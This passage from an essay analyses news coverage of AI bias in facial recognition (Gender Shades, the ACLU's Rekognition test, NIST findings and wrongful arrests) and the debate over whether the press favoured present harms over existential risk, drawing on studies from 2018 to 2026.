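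Amazon was less receptive. Matt Wood, a manager at its cloud business, published a reply within days, *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition* (2019). Amazon mainly objected that facial analysis and facial recognition are different technologies, so a test of one could not measure the accuracy of the other.

### Guessing gender is not identifying people

Amazon had a point, and the press had helped to blur the distinction between identifying people and classifying their gender. Wired covered the study on 6 February 2018 under the headline "Photo Algorithms ID White Men Fine—Black Women, Not So Much", although the software had not identified anyone. Three days later the New York Times published Lohr (2018), *Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy*, but the article's opening does explain that the software was telling men from women. Wired's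 next headline on the subject, on 29 March, was "How Coders Are Fighting Bias in Facial Recognition Software".

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) complained about this confusion the following year. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) wrote that people had widely cited studies of gender classification as evidence against facial recognition, even though those studies had not tested it.

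A gender classifier assigns a single photograph to one of the categories its developers built into it. A facial recognition system instead converts a face into a list of numbers, compares that list with the list for another face and scores how similar they are. If the score reaches a threshold that somebody has set, the system reports a match. It can wrongly match two different people (a false positive) or fail to match two photographs of the same person (a false negative).

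The consequences of an error depend on how facial recognition is used. If a phone fails to recognize its owner, a false negative, the owner can try again. A false positive in a police search of a large database can put an innocent person on a list of suspects. The 34.7% figure measures a different error, the misclassification of women as men, so it is not direct evidence about wrongful arrests. Buolamwini and Gebru had not claimed that it was, and they wrote that future work should test identification and verification in the same way.

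### Amazon's software and the members of Congress

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group, tested recognition itself, using Amazon's software, Rekognition, to build a database of 25,000 public arrest photographs and search it for every member of Congress. The test cost $12.33. Snow (2018) reported the results on 26 July in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*. Wired's headline the same day was "Lawmakers Can't Ignore Facial Recognition's Bias Anymore".

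Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress. Roughly one in ten members of colour was falsely matched, compared with one in 25 of the others. If the errors had been spread randomly among members, a result this lopsided would have occurred less than 2% of the time. The arrest photographs may explain part of the disparity. If they included a large share of people of colour, members of colour had more potential lookalikes in the database. The result would still be relevant to policing, since police also search databases of arrest photographs.

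Amazon objected that the ACLU had left the confidence threshold at the default of 80%. Wood's *Thoughts on machine learning accuracy* (2018) called that setting fine for general purposes but wrong for public safety, for which Amazon recommended 99%. An Amazon spokesperson had earlier recommended "at least 95% or higher" and said that 80% was acceptable for photographs of hot dogs and chairs, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). Amazon then ran a similar test at 99%, with more than 30 times as many faces in the database, and no member of Congress was falsely matched, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology*.

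The ACLU answered that Amazon gave all Rekognition customers the same 80% setting without asking what they were using the software for. Amazon's website also showed 80% in an example of verifying users by their faces. An independent expert had checked the ACLU's test, which resembled the way a sheriff's department in Oregon was using the software.

The 28 false matches were produced at the software's default threshold, and a stricter one would have reduced the number. But many customers never change a default, and Amazon was marketing this product to the police. Amazon's own test found no errors among 535 people, but a difference in error rates between groups could still appear over many thousands of searches. A higher threshold also makes the software miss more true matches, which gives an investigator a reason to lower it.

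After the test, Representatives Jimmy Gomez and John Lewis, two of the 28, demanded a meeting with Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos. Senator Edward Markey, another of the 28, also wrote to Amazon. Seven years later, he questioned Google about its revised AI principles. Wired reporter Lily Hay Newman later covered Buolamwini's testimony to Congress, according to MIT News.

### What the standards institute found

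NIST's December 2019 tests were far larger than any before them. Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from US arrest, visa, immigration and border records.

False positives often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In high-quality application photographs, they were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Women had two to five times as many as men. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs matters. In US arrest photographs, the highest rates were among American Indians, a group rarely mentioned in the debate over *Gender Shades*.

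False negatives, or failures to match two pictures of the same person, varied much less between groups, usually by a factor below three. In the arrest photographs, the algorithms made this error least often with Black people. In the lower-quality pictures from border crossings, the rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Whether facial recognition "works worse" on a group therefore depends on the type of error and the photographs used.

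The Security Industry Association (SIA, 2020) read the same results much more favorably, saying they confirmed that the technology worked "far more effectively" across groups than the press had reported. This is fair for the best products but not for most. Grother and colleagues detected no difference in false positives between groups for some of the most accurate search algorithms, but the majority of algorithms did show differences.

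A tenfold difference in error rates can matter even when both rates are tiny. Suppose an algorithm wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000 from one group, and one in 10,000 from another. Police search for one person from each group among 25,000 photographs of other people from the same group. In a simple model where the system compares the person's face with each photograph in turn, they should expect 0.25 false matches in the first search and 2.5 in the second. A false match is therefore unlikely in the first search but likely in the second.

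Thresholds offer no protection in one common kind of police search, where investigators can set the system to return a fixed number of candidates, say 50, however weak the resemblance. Every search for someone who isn't in the database then produces 50 wrong candidates, and avoiding a false match depends entirely on the person who reviews them. Wood had reassured readers that police used Rekognition almost entirely to narrow the field for human judgement. Grother and colleagues did not test that judgement, but they cited evidence that some people are poor at comparing faces.

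### Sales to the police

Campaigners used the research straight away. Amazon shareholders cited *Gender Shades* when they asked the company to stop selling facial recognition to police, a demand some Amazon employees were also making. Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. In 2019 San Francisco, Somerville and Oakland barred their own agencies from using facial recognition.

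The big companies took longer to act, and Amazon was still selling Rekognition to police almost two years after the ACLU's test. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM left the facial recognition business, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to police until there was a federal law governing it. Amazon extended its suspension indefinitely in 2021. The research had given the companies a reason to stop, but they seem to have acted on it only because of the protests.

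Microsoft later went further and decided to withdraw the feature that *Gender Shades* had tested. *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, from Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, quotes Microsoft's decision not to support a general tool that "purports to infer" gender, age or emotional states from faces. Critics had mostly asked for equal accuracy, but Microsoft concluded that it shouldn't offer such inferences at all.

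Police kept using facial recognition after these decisions because other companies sell the same kind of software. About 10% of US police departments use it, according to *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists.

### Error rates and rules in 2025 and 2026

Facial recognition has become much more accurate since 2018. FAS reports that in some evaluations error rates have roughly halved every two years, and that the best systems may be wrong about once in 1,000 attempts when the person cooperates and the lighting is good. The differences between groups have shrunk less reliably. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, still lists how many times more false positives each algorithm produces for the worst-off group than for the best-off. According to NIST, poor lighting can cause false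 negatives, but false positives differ between groups even in excellent photographs, partly because the training data includes few people from some groups.

Surveillance images are much harder to match than passport photographs, and the serious harm has come from their use. FAS counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, most of them of Black people. In June, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at over a dozen. Both counts are small next to the 2,878 arrests that New York's police made with the technology in its first five years, but they include only cases that somebody discovered and publicised, so the true number is surely higher.

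Poor images and police decisions contributed to these cases, along with bad software. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit, after a system matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. No algorithm could be expected to do well with that picture, and the police arrested him without corroborating evidence. Detroit police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was visibly not pregnant.

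The usual remedy is to treat a match as a lead for a person to check. FAS doubts that this is enough, because the software is often better than people at comparing faces and makes its mistakes on the hardest cases, which people are likely to get wrong too. Officers also don't always follow the rule. In November 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales found that some investigators did not know a match was intelligence, not evidence. It also found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a blog's summary of a Guardian article.

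Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people and for suspects in serious crimes. The ban does not cover searches of recorded images, such as the one that led to Gatlin's arrest.

In the United States, judges are now setting some of the rules. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Alain Vizcay Osorio had sued a detective in the town of Florence who arrested him for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank. The ruling lets the case go ahead but does not decide whether the detective is liable. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition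 Match Proceed* (2026), Osorio says in his complaint that the Florence police already had a policy against identifying a suspect from a match alone.

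## Did the coverage put present harms ahead of existential risk?

Project Maven and the dispute over facial recognition both concerned AI that already existed. This could give the impression that the techlash led the press to focus on near-term harms and give much less space to existential risk. Near-term harms are damage that existing systems do or could soon do, such as discrimination, surveillance and misuse in war. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

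Researchers who counted articles from those years found some support for the claim that coverage put present harms ahead of existential risk. Ethics became a much more common subject in 2018. But most AI news was about business and products, and few researchers counted stories about extinction, so it is hard to say how much less coverage extinction received.

### The argument over priorities

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". Baum quoted Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher, as a typical presentist. She wrote in the New York Times in 2016 that warnings about superhuman machines were "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". One of her examples was software that rated criminals in the United States and led to harsher sentences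 for African-Americans.

Presentists can accept that extinction is possible and still put present harms first. Somebody who serves a longer sentence because of a biased score has already been harmed, and researchers can measure the bias, publish the numbers and check whether the developer fixes it, as they did after *Gender Shades*. Nobody in 2018 could run such a test on a superhuman machine. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, thought the future too uncertain to plan for and compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

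The futurist argument is that if all lives matter equally, then so do the lives of people not yet born, who could far outnumber the people alive today. Extinction would prevent all those lives, so even a small chance of it deserves attention. With roughly 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction would be as bad as 7.6 million deaths in expectation, not counting future generations. Baum found it ironic that the belief in equality that makes people oppose racial bias also leads some futurists to treat that bias as a minor issue.

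Even a large risk deserves attention now only if someone can reduce it, and can do so better now than later. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued that AI more than 25 years away was not worth attention. Stuart Russell, another AI researcher, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that it could be. Russell and Dafoe had the stronger argument, because a danger's distance is a reason to wait only if preparing for it is quick.

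Other writers rejected the choice between present harms and existential risk. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, Krakovna (2018) argued that the two causes were not competing for money or talent. Donors such as Musk gave to research on advanced AI because it particularly interested them, and they would probably not have funded work on bias instead. The field was also tiny and drew different people than work on bias did.

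On media attention, Krakovna, who wanted more work on advanced AI, agreed with those focused on present harms: "I would be very happy if the media stopped writing about superintelligence altogether". Krakovna thought most such articles were alarmist and led AI researchers to dismiss the danger because they had seen only a caricature of it. So the people most worried about extinction would not necessarily have been dismayed by a shortage of stories about it in 2018.

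Baum gave similar tactical advice. He thought it would often help to emphasise near-term AI, because the public and politicians were more interested in it. He saw the important division as the one between researchers who cared about AI's effects on society and those who cared only about the science. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called it a mistake to see the two sets of concerns as disconnected in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. Krakovna's examples of shared problems were interpretability (working out how a system reaches its answers) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool it).

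Present harms and existential risk are connected, but work on one does not always help with the other. Adding darker-skinned women to a gender classifier's training photographs, for example, does nothing to keep a superhuman system under control. A newspaper with one AI reporter also has to choose which subject that reporter covers in a given week.

### Wired on superhuman AI

Wired had expressed a preference before the Maven story broke. In July 2017 Elon Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI was the "greatest risk we face as a civilization" (Morris, 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*). Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, called the remarks "alarmist" in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*.

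Wired's response that month put present harms first in its headline, *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots Distracts from Our Real AI Problems*, which Stanford CIS preserves with an excerpt. The article quoted Ryan Calo, who works on robotics policy at the University of Washington. Calo found it interesting to hear Musk talk about AI killing people when somebody had already died in a self-driving car that Musk had built. The death suggests that regulators already had plenty to do, though it has no bearing on whether Musk was right about superhuman AI.

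Kevin Kelly went further and argued that superhuman AI was a myth. Kelly was Wired's founding editor and by then its editor at large, according to Long Now, a foundation he co-founded. His widely shared 2017 essay first appeared in the online magazine Backchannel. It made five claims:

- intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase
- humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't either
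- cost will limit any attempt to reproduce human thinking in another medium
- the dimensions of intelligence are not infinite
- intelligence is only one of the things that progress requires

The New Atlantis praised the essay for attacking the habit of treating intelligence as a single, bounded thing. But *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, pointed out that all five claims could be true and superintelligence could still exist, because a machine could outperform people without thinking like them or having unlimited intelligence.

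The post used baseball to answer Kelly's claim about dimensions. Playing center field takes running, throwing, hitting and judgement, and every major league center fielder is better than the post's author at all of them, so it makes sense to call them better at center field. In the same way, a machine that beat people in every dimension of intelligence would be smarter than they are. The author expected this to happen gradually, one dimension at a time.

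This seems right, and it refutes the part of Kelly's argument that would have ruled out existential risk. Kelly's last point is stronger. If progress also takes experiments and factories, a very intelligent system might need longer to become dangerous than some futurists assumed, giving people more time to respond.

The two pieces show that the preference for present problems already existed in 2017, although they are not a fair sample of Wired's output and an editor at large speaks mostly for himself. Maven and *Gender Shades* then provided new and better-documented examples of such problems.

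### Counting the stories

*The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) analysed 3,098 AI articles from January 2010 to May 2021, 694 of them from Wired and the rest from the New York Times, the Guardian and Gizmodo. The number of articles peaked in 2018. A computer program sorted the articles into 14 groups by vocabulary and searched them for words linked to four risks: data bias, surveillance, cybercrime or cyberwar, and "information disorder", which includes fake news.

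Data bias was the most common of the four risks counted, appearing in 931 articles, followed by surveillance in 756. References to these risks grew over the decade, and so did coverage of regulation, from two articles in 2012 to 84 in 2019. Existential risk was not one of the four, so an article entirely about human extinction would have counted as mentioning no risk unless it also used a word such as "privacy" or "cyber-attack". The results therefore can't show whether near-term harms received more coverage than existential risk.

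The method also counts some articles that only touch on a harm. Words such as "racism" and "sexism" counted as signs of data bias, and 155 of the 931 articles came from a group called "Robots in Culture", whose typical words include "fiction", "novel" and "story". Some of these articles may have been about prejudice in a fictional plot. Human coders who checked 210 articles mostly agreed with the program, so the problem is probably modest.

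Nguyen and Hekman's figures also contain an arithmetic error. They report that 1,761 articles, or 54.9%, mentioned at least one of the four risks, but 1,761 is 56.8% of the 3,098 articles. A share of 54.9% would be about 1,701, so one digit may be wrong. Either way, more than half the articles mentioned a risk.

Wired's tone was slightly more positive than that of the general newspapers. On a scale where higher numbers mean more positive language, Gizmodo averaged 0.32, Wired 0.08, the Guardian −0.02 and the New York Times −0.15. This fits Wired's reputation for liking technology, but the gaps are small compared with the standard deviation among Wired's own articles, which was 0.81. The averages also cover the whole period, so they don't measure how critical Wired was in 2018.

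Nguyen and Hekman also found that a few reporters wrote a large share of the AI news. Tom Simonite was one of Wired's most prolific, and his stories included the one about Maven's expansion. The magazine's apparent editorial line may partly reflect his sense of what was worth covering.

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, come closer to testing the claim because they included threats to human existence in their list of risks. They sampled 399 articles published in five US newspapers between January 2009 and mid-September 2018. Ethics came up in 8.1% of the 2017 articles (about 10) and 26.8% of the 2018 articles (about 38).

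That is the clearest sign of a turn towards near-term harms in any of these studies. But "threat", a separate topic, also reached a record in 2018, and over the whole period it was the main topic of 34 articles, compared with 25 for ethics. Chuan and colleagues don't say exactly what counted as a threat, so some of the 34 may not have been about extinction.

The newspapers were fairly specific about misuse, privacy and lost jobs, but vague about threats to human existence. This is what we would expect if reporters had actual cases of the present harms but only forecasts of the existential ones. Most of the articles that covered ethics also just raised a general worry in the title, introduction or conclusion, without developing it.

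Business was a topic in 66% of the sample, far more than either ethics or threat. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a factsheet by Brennen, Nielsen and Philip Howard, found that British coverage also leaned toward business. It covers 760 articles published from January to August 2018 in six outlets, including Wired's UK edition. Nearly 60% of the news articles were prompted by an industry event, such as a product launch, and 1% by a protest.

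Those eight months included the whole Google revolt over Maven, from the first news report to the company's retreat. An event that now seems central to the year's AI news therefore prompted very little of what British readers saw. Reporters also depended on companies for information. Nielsen writes in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that industry supplied 33% of the individual sources, almost twice as many as universities.

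Musk and his fears of an AI takeover came up in 88 of the 760 articles, or about 12%, and more than half of those were in MailOnline, a tabloid. British readers seem to have met the idea largely through a celebrity, and often in a tabloid, which would help explain why Krakovna wanted the press to drop the subject. But a mention is a much lower bar than a peg, the event that prompts an article, so the figure doesn't mean that extinction got twelve times the coverage of protest.

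Left-leaning British outlets stressed ethics and discrimination, while right-leaning ones stressed economics and geopolitics. Nguyen and Hekman acknowledge that the New York Times and the Guardian both lean left, so bias probably made up a larger share of the AI coverage in their sample than in the press as a whole.

### Where do killer robots belong?

News about autonomous weapons is hard to classify as coverage of either present harms or existential risk. In August 2017, 116 entrepreneurs, including Musk, warned the United Nations in a letter that such weapons would open a "Pandora's Box". Several newspapers reported that the signatories wanted a ban on "killer robots". Simonite (2017) objected in the Wired article *Sorry, Banning 'Killer Robots' Just Isn't Practical* that the letter didn't explicitly ask for one.

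These weapons look like a near-term harm, because armies could build them with technology that was nearly available and the victims would be ordinary casualties of war. The warning was also partly about humans losing control of machines, and it came from some of the same people who feared human extinction. A month earlier, a Wired headline had used "killer robots" to describe Musk's fear of a machine takeover, whereas the phrase now referred to battlefield weapons.

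Nguyen and Hekman's program put 110 articles in a group about AI weapons. The group's typical words include "lethal" and "ban", but also "contract" and "letter", so it probably mixes coverage of the campaign against autonomous weapons with coverage of the protest over Maven. To compare near-term and existential coverage, a researcher would have to split these articles by hand, and reasonable people would split them differently.

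### Does one fear crowd out the other?

In using the word "distraction", Crawford assumes that attention to one danger takes attention from another. There is some evidence against this, because coverage of ethics and of threat both rose in the American newspapers in 2018. AI coverage overall had been growing fast, so each subject could gain space without taking any from the other.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested the assumption on readers. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 American and British participants. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

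Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. Across the groups, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

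One contrary result came from the second experiment, where the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple hypotheses. It was probably chance, because the third and largest experiment found no such effect (its estimate was slightly positive).

Hoes and Gilardi's result is good news for anyone who wants to discuss both dangers, but it answers only part of Crawford's complaint. An editor may drop a story about biased sentencing to make room for one about extinction, and readers who never hear about the case can't worry about it. The experiments also didn't measure what happens when a minister has time for only one AI bill. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher whose work Nielsen describes, argues that the press does divert attention from present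 harms by leading with extinction. Testing her claim would require tracking what newsrooms and governments drop when they take up extinction.

### From 2019 to late 2026

The emphasis on the present outlasted 2018. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found that AI coverage in three leading US newspapers peaked in 2019, fell, and then surged in 2023 after ChatGPT launched. They also studied 208 articles from the quiet period between July 2021 and June 2022, and found that these discussed everyday uses and current effects more than speculative futures.

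Existential risk became a mainstream political subject in 2023. That May, leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Soon afterwards, an editorial in the journal Nature called for people to stop talking about AI doomsday. Crawford had made the same argument earlier, when the concern was much less widespread. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, points out that the question had by then reached the White House and Downing Street.

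Near-term harms stayed in the news. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) examined English-language coverage in six countries and found that socioeconomic and environmental risks got the most attention. In November 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argued that campaigns about extinction had not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that people became more concerned when they heard about jobs, relationships and mental health.

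The following September, warnings of extinction reached a far larger audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from Anthropic, accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Trippenbach and colleagues may still be right, because a widely viewed post does not necessarily lead to lasting mobilisation, but the subject no longer depended on Musk and the tabloids.

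Without an article count for 2026 like those for 2018, it is unclear which kind of danger now gets more space. The bigger change may be in who gives the warnings. In 2018 the best-known warning came from a celebrity whom many AI researchers thought alarmist, but by 2026 senior researchers at a leading lab were giving similar warnings about their own work. Experts still disagree about the danger. According to Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026), a review of 81 academic papers on existential risk found many bold claims with little to back them up.

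The distraction argument has also changed. Crawford had criticised tech luminaries for worrying about the wrong thing. Kayser-Bril (2026) suspects a motive, arguing in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies fight regulation by flooding the debate with future risks, as tobacco companies did by sowing doubt about the science. Some people also read Hubinger's post that way, as calculated fear marketing. But Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which would be a strange admission to include in marketing.
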